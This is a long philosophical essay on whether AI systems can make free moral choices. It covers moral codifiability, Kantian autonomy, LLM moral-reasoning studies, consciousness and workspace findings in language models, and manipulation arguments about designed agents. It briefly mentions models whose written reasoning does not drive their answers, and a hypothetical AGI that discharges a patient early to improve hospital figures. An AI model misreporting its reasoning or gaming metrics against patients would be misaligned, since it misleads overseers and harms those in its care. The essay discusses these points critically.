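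Ratajczyk draws on Murdoch and on the American philosopher John Dewey, who described deliberation as a *dramatic rehearsal* in which a person plays out possible actions in imagination before committing to one. The doctor might picture a porter wheeling A downstairs, the nurse settling her, and the lights going off in an otherwise empty room. If the doctor knows that A hates being alone, she will probably remember this as she rehearses, and she may ask the nurse to sit with A or drop the plan. She needs to see A rightly to tell whether either option is better.

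The bed system can compare options only by its score, so it would count the recovery room as an improvement because both patients had monitored beds. Ratajczyk's cases involve people who *aim* at a moral improvement, and it is not enough for a new option to turn out kind by luck. Creativity can also serve bad ends, as it would if a system discovered a new way to frighten patients into leaving early.

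### Whether ethics can be written down

Aristotle compared questions of conduct with questions of medicine and navigation. None of them has fixed answers, he thought, so people have to consider what suits the occasion. The modern version of this idea is the *uncodifiability thesis*, which holds that no complete set of general rules could state which features of a situation matter morally and how they matter. Sanwoolu (2025) gives an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy:

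1. Causing someone pain is wrong.
2. It is not wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment for an offence.
3. It is wrong after all if the court convicted the person unjustly.

McDowell argued that however subtle we made a moral code by writing exceptions into it, cases would still turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong.

Following Martha Nussbaum, Graff (2024) argues that rules can't settle every moral decision because they can cover only features that recur, whereas what someone owes a friend may depend on a history that no other friendship shares. Graff imagines a care robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should alert the family depends on how clearly the patient is thinking and whether his relatives are overbearing. If a rule said to alert them when they are "appropriately concerned", the robot would still have to recognise appropriate concern,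 which people show through their words, visits and tone of voice in more ways than any list could cover.

Defenders of moral principles can accept much of this. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought that any moral code must allow for unusual circumstances. But the thesis is a serious problem for a machine that has only a list of moral rules and no judgement about when to apply them.

It is less of a problem for a neural network, which learns from examples. Dancy himself suggested that such networks might learn to tell right from wrong without principles. In 2006 Marcello Guarini trained a network on the intuitions of 60 college students about a set of moral examples, and it classified new examples with some accuracy.

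McDowell's uncodifiability thesis concerns rules that somebody could state in terms such as "promise" and "harm" and apply mechanically. A sceptic could object that a trained network is still a code, because a finite list of numbers fixes every answer it gives. But if the thesis covered every fixed mechanism, it would also count against a physical brain having moral judgement. The thesis therefore does not show that a learning system will lack moral judgement.

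### Whether examples are enough

Graff accepts that networks can avoid the problem with rules but raises another. Wittgenstein pointed out that one can continue any finite set of examples in indefinitely many ways. People mostly continue them in the same way because they share what he called a *form of life*, which includes similar bodies, natural reactions and upbringings. A child who has hit her brother hears her father's tone when he says it was wrong, sees her brother crying, and has to say how she would feel in his place. Graff says a network gets only a label such as "wrong". His care robot might learn to stop a patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread, and then stop him from buying gluten-free bread too, because it had learned to recognise a loaf by its shape without learning the purpose of the diet.

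Graff argues that more examples would not correct such mistakes as readily as they have in image recognition, because moral situations are much harder to put into a training set. What matters in them may include memories that two people share. Society also changes, so new cases will keep falling outside the old examples. He grants that a trained system could in principle do the right thing at least as often as a good person does. But he objects that nobody could know this in advance, because the system would not show the signs of understanding that people look for in one another, such as the reasons they give and how they respond to correction.

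Language models weaken this objection. They learn from people's explanations, apologies, quarrels and novels as well as from labels, and would be unlikely to confuse gluten with the shape of a loaf. A person can ask a model for its reasons, tell it to consider the patient's point of view, and see whether its next answer improves. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to respond appropriately when people blamed them, which makes building that ability a task for engineers.

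But training on human text also makes a model good at producing signs of understanding whether or not it understands. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the reasoning steps models write have almost no effect on their answers. A correction may also last only until the conversation ends, unless the developers retrain the model or it keeps notes. So Graff was probably wrong that machines cannot show these signs, but right that people need a reason to trust them. Varied tests and study of the model's internal workings would be better evidence than how sensible the model sounds.

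Graff would let machines make moral decisions in narrow public matters, where people can list nearly every relevant feature and say exactly how it counts. Disaster triage may qualify, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it. He excludes decisions that require discretion. His example is the Dutch tax office, which falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms instead of looking at each case.

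The choice between A and B may be similar enough to triage for a checklist to handle. But a checklist covers only the options its writers thought of, so it could miss the recovery room. The decisions that seem safest to give to a rule-based machine are therefore those with the least room for insight.

### Acting for the right reasons

A system that always did the right thing might still do it for a bad reason, or for no reason of its own. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser based an argument against autonomous weapons on this possibility. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they thought earlier objections were too contingent because they relied on shortcomings of the technology. They wanted an objection that would hold even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as people do.

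They imagine a racist who joins his country's army in a just war. He kills only enemy soldiers whom the rules of war allow him to kill, but he does it out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, although he breaks no rule. A machine does not hate anyone, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that it does not act for a good reason either:

1. To act for a reason, an agent must have certain attitudes, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, or must take some fact to count in favour of the action.
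2. Machines have no such attitudes.
3. So machines cannot act for the right reasons.
4. It is wrong, other things being equal, to leave decisions about life and death to something that cannot act for the right reasons.

They accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in the journal *Res Publica*, contends that the argument fails.

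Step 2 is open to doubt, since List's definitions of belief and desire allow a machine to have both. Suppose engineers found a state in the bed system that represented A's fear of falling, and the system stopped protecting her when they removed it. It would be natural to say that her fear had been one of the system's reasons for protecting her. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would probably say that an internal state with the right effects is not an attitude, and Carissa Véliz would add that moral agency requires sentience. They would then need to explain what the system is missing.

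Step 4 is weaker for hospitals than for war. If B is seriously ill, he may well prefer a system that reliably finds him a bed to a caring doctor who often fails to find one. That would justify using the system, but it would not make the system's choice a free *moral* choice, which still depends on the system's reasons.

### Giving oneself the moral law

Kant made acting for the right reason central to freedom. Someone who acts only on appetite, or because of an order, follows a law that comes from outside her own reason. Kant called this *heteronomy*. She has *autonomy* when she acts on a law that her own reason gives her. To find out whether an action is permissible, she asks whether she could will that everyone act on her *maxim*, the principle she means to act on. In one of Kant's examples, a man wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. If everyone did this,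 nobody would believe such promises, so making one would no longer get him the money.

Kantian freedom does not require inventing anything. The doctor who refused to move her colleague's aunt up the waiting list had only one option in mind, and she had no freedom by Simonton's equations. Kant would call her free if she refused because taking the money would be wrong. She does need to understand the situation correctly, because her maxim has to include the relevant facts. Premise 1 therefore does little to support a Kantian sceptic's case against machines if "insight" means devising new options.

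Kant had a low opinion of freedom that consists only in being moved by causes inside oneself. He compared it to the freedom of a turnspit, which moves by itself once somebody has wound it up. Sanwoolu makes a similar point about AI. She thinks it lacks both kinds of freedom that Kant's theory requires: *negative* freedom, or independence from determining causes, and *positive* freedom, the power to govern itself by a law of reason. Its rules come instead from its programming and training data.

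Parents teach their children moral rules too, so the fact that a machine's rules came from outside cannot be decisive. A Kantian should instead consider whether the agent can come to accept a rule for good reasons and reject one that fails the test. The point about causes applies to everything in nature, but Kant exempted people by holding that they can also regard themselves as belonging to a realm beyond natural causes. Anyone who gives up that doctrine has to explain why a person's reasoning can be self-legislation and a machine's never can.

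Sanwoolu nevertheless thinks that AI could use Kant's test without being a moral agent. In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she compares such an AI to a child who learns honesty by copying adults. The difficulty is forming the right maxim. Suppose you promised Toby $5,000 because he threatened you. The maxim "Always keep promises" leaves out the threat. Someone with *practical judgement*, the ability to connect a general rule with a particular case, would notice the threat and revise the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress.

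Sanwoolu claims that language models have a functional equivalent. Most are *transformers*, which use self-attention, a computation that weighs how much each part of a text bears on the others. A mention of threats, for example, can change how the model treats the word "promise". To illustrate her claim, she told Google's Gemini that a man called Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for his maxim. Gemini suggested that Harry was willing to waste energy, and said that resources would run out if everyone did so. When she asked for other maxims, it suggested that he might be unable to afford a better oven, and said this case was trickier.

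One conversation about baking is weak evidence. Gemini mentioned Harry's poverty only after she asked for alternatives, and its objection to wasting energy was mostly about bad consequences rather than whether the maxim would defeat itself. Self-attention also contributes to every answer a transformer gives, including foolish ones, so it cannot be equivalent to *good* judgement and is at most part of what produces it.

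These objections don't refute her more modest claim that a machine could act in line with Kant's test by imitation. But imitation helps less when nobody has faced the situation before. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements.

An essay in Aeon on building "artificial souls" separates three capacities that people tend to run together when they talk about freedom:

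- *Wisdom* is the capacity to use one's intelligence well, which includes reframing a problem when one is stuck. The essay mentions AlphaZero, a program that could beat any human chess player but "would never think to flip the board or bribe a judge".
- *Creativity* is the capacity to invent rules.
- *Autonomy* is the capacity to question one's own motives.

The essay predicts that machines will become more creative and may become wise, but argues that neither creativity nor wisdom would make them autonomous. It draws on Kant to say that a free agent acts on reasons others can assess, and on Hegel to say that the agent must revise its principles when they conflict. An agent whose other motives were all determined by one fixed priority, such as survival, would not be choosing for itself. The bed system could therefore think of the recovery room and still lack autonomy, because it cannot ask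 whether filling beds is always worth doing. The essay recommends building machines that can ask such questions and treating them as equals, but it does not explain how to tell whether a machine is questioning its motives or only writing as if it were.

### Tests of moral reasoning in language models

Graff defines *moral competence* as reliably doing the right thing because of one's capacities and not by luck. It is possible to give good moral answers without it. A student who had memorised the answers to an ethics exam would get full marks without being competent. The same could be true of a language model that met similar questions in training.

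*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one group of people or another. The choices of proprietary models, and of open models with more than 10 billion parameters, were relatively close to human preferences, although newer versions were not always closer than older ones.

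Even so, Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, warn against concluding that intelligence makes a machine moral. They attribute the better agreement of more capable models largely to deliberate safety training, and point out that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. Agreeing with most people also does not guarantee being right. Because the car had only two options, the experiment could not show whether a model would think of a third.

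Another study found that a model's answer can depend on the question's wording. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most of the models leaned towards "no" either way, which in effect reversed their advice. The moral reasons had not changed, so the models were not responding only to them. These questions also came with fixed options.

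Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, came closer to testing whether models see a situation correctly. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on five skills, including picking out the morally relevant features of a case and recognising when more information was needed. On standard examples, which make the relevant features obvious, the models generally did better than ordinary people. When the researchers buried those features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. This supports Graff's worry about moral sensitivity, but it shows a weakness in some models, not a limit on all of them. The five skills did not include devising a new option.

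An advice column leaves a model more room for moral invention, because the model can propose any course of action. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered letters to The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. Americans compared its replies with the columnist's and rated the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But they rated the advice as a whole, not whether it contained a better option that the letter-writer had missed. Fluent writing may also have raised the ratings.

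All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better. Even if they do, the studies largely don't test whether a model can come up with options of its own. A more direct test could give a model several pages of ward notes that mention the recovery room among many other details, and ask it to choose between discharging A and turning B away. The examiners would record whether the model proposed the recovery room without any hint. They would then change the notes so that the nurse was off sick or A panicked when left alone, and check whether the model still proposed it. A model that suggested the recovery room every time would have found a clever answer but failed to recognise when it was wrong.

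## Whether a free moral choice needs consciousness

Even if the bed system passed a test like the one with the ward notes, a sceptic could object that it feels nothing for A and so cannot have made a free moral choice. The sceptic could mean that free will needs consciousness, that moral agency does, or that insight does. These claims rest on different arguments, and one could be true while the others are false.

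"Consciousness" is also ambiguous. Following Ned Block, philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, from *access consciousness*. Information is access conscious if memory, reasoning and other mental systems can use it. The doctor's knowledge that A is frightened is access conscious if she can mention it to the nurse and weigh it against B's needs. It is phenomenally conscious if thinking about it feels like something to her. In people the two usually go together. A philosophical *zombie*, an imaginary creature that functions exactly like a person but feels nothing, would have only access consciousness.

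### Free will without experience

List thinks that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A zombie, which has no consciousness, could act on its goals, have options and control what it did, so it would meet his three conditions for free will. A passive "experience machine" might have experiences without ever choosing anything. People and other complex animals may well have both, but List considers this a contingent fact. He also distinguishes free will from the *experience* of free will, since somebody could feel free and be mistaken.

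He acknowledges that some philosophers think agency requires consciousness, which would make the connection necessary. He leaves this requirement out because he prefers definitions that assume as little as possible. That keeps the questions separate, but he has therefore shown only that free will *as he defines it* does not include consciousness. Someone who thinks a being without feelings has no real desires will say the zombie already fails his first condition. The Sharif philosophers, who think caring about a value takes emotion, have a similar complaint.

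Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues argue in *Only what exists can cause* (2022) that nothing unconscious can have genuine free will. They say people generally recognise that free will requires consciousness, but List says mainstream philosophy treats the two separately. Appealing to consensus therefore will not help either side.

Their argument depends on *integrated information theory*, which starts from what is true of every experience and infers what a physical system must be like to have one. Every experience exists for its subject and forms a single whole. Nobody sees the left side of a room in one experience and the right side in another. So, they argue, the physical basis of an experience must have causal power over itself, and must have it as a single whole.

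The theory measures this with a number, φ (phi), which is how much of its causal power over itself a system would lose if it were cut in two at its weakest point. If φ is zero, the system is only a collection of parts. Where possible systems overlap, as a brain overlaps with each of its regions, only the one with the highest φ exists "for itself", and everything else exists only from the point of view of some conscious observer.

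Tononi and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that only what exists for itself can properly cause anything. On this view, when the doctor decides to move A, the conscious doctor exists and causes the decision, and her neurons do not exist alongside her as rival causes. A scientist who knew the state of every neuron might still predict what she would do, but Tononi and colleagues reply that predicting a decision is different from causing it. If two identical rows of dominoes start falling together, the fall of the third domino in one row can be used to predict the fall of the fourth in both rows, but it causes only the fourth in its own row to fall.

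Consciousness is not enough for free will on this account. A driver on an empty road who is absorbed in the radio is conscious, but she is not exercising free will because no alternative occurs to her. To exercise it, she would have to think of an alternative, consider reasons, make a decision and control the action that follows.

The theory rules out free will in ordinary digital computers, however well they behave. Tononi and colleagues compare a circuit of four logic gates with a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it. Although the two do the same thing, the circuit has a φ above zero and the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Parts of the computer, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a φ above zero, but it would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. According to the theory, the computer does not exist for itself, so it cannot properly cause anything.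 Tononi and colleagues say that size makes no difference, so the argument would also apply to an AGI in a data centre and to a perfect simulation of the doctor's brain.

Even if the theory is right about which things are conscious, its claim about causes needs separate support. Tononi and colleagues point out that people can lose the cerebellum, which has far more neurons than the cortex, without any direct effect on consciousness. They also cite studies in which causal interactions within the cortex broke down when people lost consciousness. This is evidence about where consciousness occurs and when it stops, but it does not show that unconscious things cannot be causes. They accept that a rock that rolls downhill into an empty car causes the damage only in a derivative sense, as "dust causing dust".

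A compatibilist can reply that the derivative sense is enough for the control that List's two counterfactuals describe. The theory would also make freedom depend on how a system is wired. Tononi and colleagues leave aside quantum computers and fully *neuromorphic* ones, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. If a neuromorphic machine had a high φ, it and a conventional computer could assign every patient the same bed for the same stated reasons, but under the theory only the neuromorphic machine could be choosing freely.

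### A moral agent that feels nothing

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines engineers asking philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent, when nobody can make it phenomenally conscious. She defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She says the robot would need access consciousness, but argues that it could have all four of the capacities most likely to require phenomenal consciousness without being phenomenally conscious.

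The first is *action*. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without any conscious experience of believing it, and still rely on the belief when she packs her passport for Zurich. Desires are harder, because wanting something often has a feel, but a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Semler also argues against theories that identify desire with pleasure, because if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is distinct from the desire.

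The robot also needs *moral concepts*, such as wrongness, equality and pain. Having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. If the robot can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, it should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Pain is the obvious difficulty, but Semler points out that people have a third-person concept of pain, which they use to think about someone else's pain. The robot could know that people want their pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like.

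*Responsiveness to moral reasons* has three parts. Suppose a robot's quickest way home would injure a bystander. The robot must notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason to go the long way round, and be ready to take the quick route if the bystander leaves. People often notice morally relevant facts through their feelings, but they can also learn from a written report that someone's rights have been violated. Semler thinks the agent must get the information, but how it does so doesn't matter.

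Her fourth capacity is *moral understanding*, or grasping why an action is right or wrong. A person could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without it. By a standard Semler borrows from the philosopher Alison Hills, someone who understands why lying is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Semler says that these abilities involve reasoning and require no particular feeling. She adds that people understand the moral importance of many things they have never felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and people can see that making octopuses suffer is wrong even though they cannot imagine what an octopus feels.

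Even with all four capacities, the robot would need a motive to act well. Semler points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If a person can help a stranger for the stranger's sake, the prospect of feeling good is not the only possible moral motive.

The argument about understanding is the weakest, because everyone in Semler's examples has felt something. Someone who has been cold and frightened may draw on that experience when thinking about refugees. Semler acknowledges this and calls her claim partly speculative, because no unconscious being with moral understanding exists yet. She argues that her opponents now have to explain what a minimum of experience would add.

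Her conclusion is only about what is possible. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack mental states and have very little moral competence. She is therefore more pessimistic than Martela about the systems of that time, although, unlike many sceptics, she does not require consciousness.

### Moral zombies

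Kenneth Einar Himma argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. On his view, a zombie doctor who compared the beds and reached the right answer would not have deliberated. This is hard to argue about without assuming the conclusion, because anyone who defines deliberation purely by what it does, or partly by experience, has already taken a side on Himma's claim.

Carissa Véliz, one of the supervisors of Semler's thesis, gives a fuller argument in *Moral zombies* (2021). She imagines creatures that keep promises, give to charity, insult people and betray them exactly as human beings do, but feel no pleasure, pain, guilt or empathy. She argues that the idea that such a creature could be a moral agent is incoherent, and that algorithms are a limited kind of zombie.

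Véliz's main reason is that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. People, by contrast, have what she calls an internal moral lab. When they imagine injuring someone, they remember what pain is like and flinch, and this helps guide what they do. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason when it steps off.

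Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can surely step off someone's foot because it hurts her. Véliz could reply that they have felt other kinds of distress, since she thinks an agent needs only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. So the case shows that an agent need not have felt the victim's kind of pain, but not that it could do without experience altogether.

Véliz also says that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it by giving it good reasons. Her example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by looking for poor people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. It cannot wonder whether this is wrong and look for more ethical work. That was a fair description of such software in 2021, but it fits language models less well. The models in Porter's study changed their moral judgements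 when Porter gave them new considerations in words. This weakens the part of Véliz's case that rests on what machines cannot do, though it does not show that the models cared about anything.

### Blame, guilt and the meaning of "moral agent"

Some of the disagreement between Véliz and Semler is about facts. Véliz doubts that engineers will ever reproduce human moral judgement in something that cannot feel, partly because she thinks, like McDowell, that morality cannot be captured in a set of rules. Semler answers that her robot need not follow a list of rules. Véliz also takes psychopaths as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion does not produce moral agency. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that other defects, such as poor rational self-control, may explain their behaviour. Research on psychopaths could help settle the disagreement. Tests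 of machines on unfamiliar cases could help too, but only if both sides agreed that the machine felt nothing.

The zombie raises a different kind of disagreement, one that no test of its behaviour could settle, because by definition it does whatever a person would do. If it hurts someone, it can explain why that was wrong and offer compensation. Semler sees no reason to deny that it is responsible, whereas Véliz says it has no idea what it has done. They disagree about whether "understanding" and "valuing" include feeling, and therefore about what "moral agent" means.

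The question matters in practice because people blame moral agents. Some philosophers, including P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker, put emotions at the centre of moral responsibility. If blaming someone means demanding that she feel guilty, and guilt is painful by nature, there is no point in blaming a zombie, which cannot feel pain. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be just a show of punishment, because only a being that values freedom can suffer from losing it. But blame can also mean judging that an agent ignored a reason it could have followed and demanding that it put things right, and a zombie could meet that demand.

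Semler accepts that her argument will not convince people who hold emotion-centred theories. It seems that an unfeeling system might be answerable for its choices without being a fit target for guilt or punishment. Semler similarly says in her thesis that a lack of consciousness would bar an artificial moral agent from certain roles in the moral community. If the bed system left A alone in the dark, it might owe her an explanation and a different room, but its apology would lack the remorse that people usually want.

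Véliz and the Sharif philosophers both worry that developers would use such terms to escape blame, but their worry is not evidence about what a machine can understand.

### Whether the "aha" does any work

The psychology of insight suggests that much of problem-solving happens before anything reaches consciousness, whereas Trumbull treats consciousness as the source of novelty. Jung-Beeman and colleagues cite word-puzzle experiments suggesting that part of the answer was active in people's minds before they solved the puzzle. The "aha" might therefore be only the moment when people become aware of a solution that unconscious processes had already found.

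But those people could not yet say the answer, check it or write it down. Likewise, the doctor's brain may have connected the empty recovery room with her two patients before she noticed, but she cannot ring the nurse about the idea until it becomes conscious. Becoming conscious therefore at least makes the idea available to the rest of her mind. The feeling may also lead her to stop searching and trust the idea, sometimes unwisely, since solving an unrelated anagram can make a claim seem truer. This shows that the state people call an "aha" affects what they believe, but not that its *felt quality* makes the difference, because a zombie whose confidence rose at the same moment would also stop searching.

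In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. On his account, consciousness matters because it makes information available to a person's memory, planning, speech and values, so she can assess what she is doing in light of everything she cares about. Information that affects her unconsciously reaches fewer of these systems, so the resulting action may not express her attitudes as a whole.

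One of Levy's cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove to his parents-in-law's house in 1987 and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him. Parks could respond to the road well enough to drive, but on Levy's account he could not connect the fact that he was attacking someone he was fond of with the values that would normally have stopped him.

Levy's argument does not depend on what any of this feels like. Semler cites him when she says that moral agency requires access consciousness. Levy also does not require people to know where their ideas come from. The doctor can be responsible for moving A even though she cannot say what made her think of the recovery room, as long as she is aware of A's fear and of the risk to her.

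In a machine, morally important information would have to reach all the processes that need it. Suppose one part of the bed system assigns rooms by a score, and another part writes a sympathetic note about A's fear of being alone. The note mentions the fear, but the part that chose the room never received that information. A system in which the same information affected the choice of room, the call to the nurse and the explanation to A's family would come much closer to what Levy has in mind, whether or not it felt anything.

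*Moral* insight may be a special case, because feelings help people notice what is wrong in a situation. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa argues that emotional experience gives a more complete picture of what makes an action wrong. But Semler points out that Sliwa also allows for other ways to reach moral understanding. A nurse may notice A's terror by feeling a little of it himself, while a system may infer it from A's pulse and her questions about the lights. The nurse's way may be quicker and harder to replace, but it is not obviously the only one.

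### A workspace in a language model

Levy draws on *global workspace theory*, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed further with Jean-Pierre Changeux. According to this theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and inaccessible, while a small set of representations becomes available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported finding something similar in a language model (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

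A language model passes text through many layers, each of which produces a pattern of internal activity. The researchers built a tool called the *Jacobian lens* to find out which concepts in these patterns the model was ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how the model's internal activity affects its eventual output, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the set of representations it picks out the *J-space*.

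They report that the J-space has all five of the properties they associate with a global workspace. One of these, availability for report, is unsurprising because they identified the J-space by looking for representations that were ready to be put into words. The finding that the same representations also serve reasoning and flexible use is more informative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the thoughts that people can describe, control and reason with, as opposed to the automatic processing that adjusts posture. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers.

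This is evidence about availability, the feature Levy cares about. It could also help with the problem Zhao and colleagues raised, that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with its answer. Researchers could look for A's fear in the model's internal activity and then apply List's test for control. Finding the fear in the J-space would not be enough, since a model might be about to mention the fear without using it to choose.

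The study is recent, and Anthropic carried it out on its own model. Anthropic invited outside commentaries, and Dehaene and Naccache say the report was still changing during their discussions with one of its authors, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but it is not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

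### Whether present systems are conscious

Experts disagree about whether any AI system is conscious, and they have no accepted test for it. Much of the dispute is about which theory of consciousness is right. Some supporters of global workspace theory think consciousness is just the right kind of availability of information. They would treat a workspace in a language model as evidence that the model is conscious, though they could argue about how closely that workspace resembles the brain's. For Tononi and colleagues, the J-space is irrelevant as long as the model runs on a conventional digital computer. Philosophers who think zombies are possible can accept the whole finding and still ask whether the model feels anything.

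In 2021 Véliz saw no more evidence that algorithms could feel than that rocks could, and she suspected that feeling might need a living body that sweats and has a heartbeat. David Chalmers was less dismissive in 2023. He put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10%, but thought it would be higher for their successors. Neither took the workspace study into account.

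Asking a model whether it is conscious does not help much either, because training on human writing would let it describe a frightening night in the recovery room even if it had never felt anything.

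## Whether free choice can be engineered or has to emerge

Engineers who can train a system to describe a frightening night could also train it to consider A's fear when it gives her a room. A sceptic might accept that such a system acts on a moral reason, and even that it needs no feelings to do so, but still credit the engineers for its kindness. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä take roughly this view. They argue that a robot could have every capacity a moral agent needs and still not be responsible for what it does, because other agents designed its character. The doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* examines their claim at length.

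Engineers call a car autonomous if it drives without anyone controlling it from moment to moment. Hakli and Mäkelä use the word in the more demanding sense of self-rule. The car isn't autonomous in that sense, because it chose neither its destination nor the rules of the road.

### Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers have worked out the worry about makers most carefully in stories about people. In one by Alfred Mele, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact state, so she can work out which fertilised egg will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that egg in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up healthy, self-controlled and good at deliberating. Thirty years later he considers what to do, judges one action best, and does just what Diana planned. Fischer, in *The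 Zygote Argument remixed*, sets out the argument that Mele bases on this story:

1. Because of how his zygote came about in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way any normal human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
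3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele is undecided about premise 1, so he does not accept the conclusion. The hospital manager who tried random seeds until the bed system overlooked the recovery room did what Diana did on a smaller scale. Both left the agent's goals alone and picked the starting point that would lead it to do what they wanted.

Derk Pereboom uses four cases instead of one. In each, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons, after deliberating in a way that meets the usual compatibilist conditions. In the table, these cases appear beside one in which an AGI that manages a hospital's beds sends A home too early to improve the hospital's figures.

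| Case | Professor Plum | A trained AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning strongly selfish. | An engineer alters its internal activity just before it decides, so that the figures count for more. |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. | Its developers trained it to put the figures first. |
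| 3 | He acquired the same tendency from a selfish society. | It acquired the same priority from records of how hospitals behave. |
| 4 | He acquired it in an ordinary deterministic world, with no manipulators. | It acquired it through a deterministic process that nobody steered. |

Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters for responsibility. If Plum is not responsible in Case 1, he is not responsible in Case 2, and so on to Case 4, which is everyone's situation if determinism is true. A present-day language model falls between Cases 2 and 3, because it learns from a vast amount of human writing and its developers then train it towards the behaviour they want.

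If these arguments succeed, neither the AGI nor the doctor in a deterministic world is free. Mickelson thinks Mele's story might show that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself. That reason would apply to everybody, whether or not determinism is true. Hakli and Mäkelä want a conclusion about robots alone, so they need a reason to excuse the AGI in Case 2 that does not also excuse humans.

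### Accepting that the designed agent is free

One reply is that Ernie and Plum are responsible after all. De Marco and Cyr call this the *hard line* in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Frankfurt took this line, holding that responsibility depends on the sort of person someone is, not on how he became that way. He saw "no paradox" in the idea that a manipulator might create a morally free agent. Gary Watson argued that if another agent's purposes can take away someone's freedom by determining what he does, then so can the natural world, which a compatibilist cannot accept.

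Fischer makes the hard line more attractive by telling the story in a different order. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they have a baby called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie does something after deliberating well. The failed contraception obviously has no bearing on whether he is responsible. The same seems true if his parents had wanted a baby, or a baby who would do that very thing, or even if they chose the moment of conception in the belief that it would make him do it. Fischer thinks it makes no difference if the goddess Diana takes the parents' place. He concludes that the debate has reached a stalemate, because Ernie seems unfree if we start with Diana but free if we start with his parents, and Mele's argument gives no reason to start with one rather than the other.

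Michael McKenna does the same with Pereboom's cases. He starts with Case 4, where someone with an open mind should be undecided about whether Plum is morally responsible, and works back to Case 1, arguing that they should be undecided there too.

Fischer's reply works only for an agent that already meets the compatibilist conditions, as Ernie does by stipulation, so it does not show that the bed system is free. It does remove one objection to calling an AGI free if that AGI responded to moral reasons as well as Ernie does.

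The hard line is much more difficult to accept when the manipulation happens partway through someone's life. Mele imagines Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of a murderer called Chuck. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him that afternoon. On Frankfurt's view she is responsible, but many people would excuse her.

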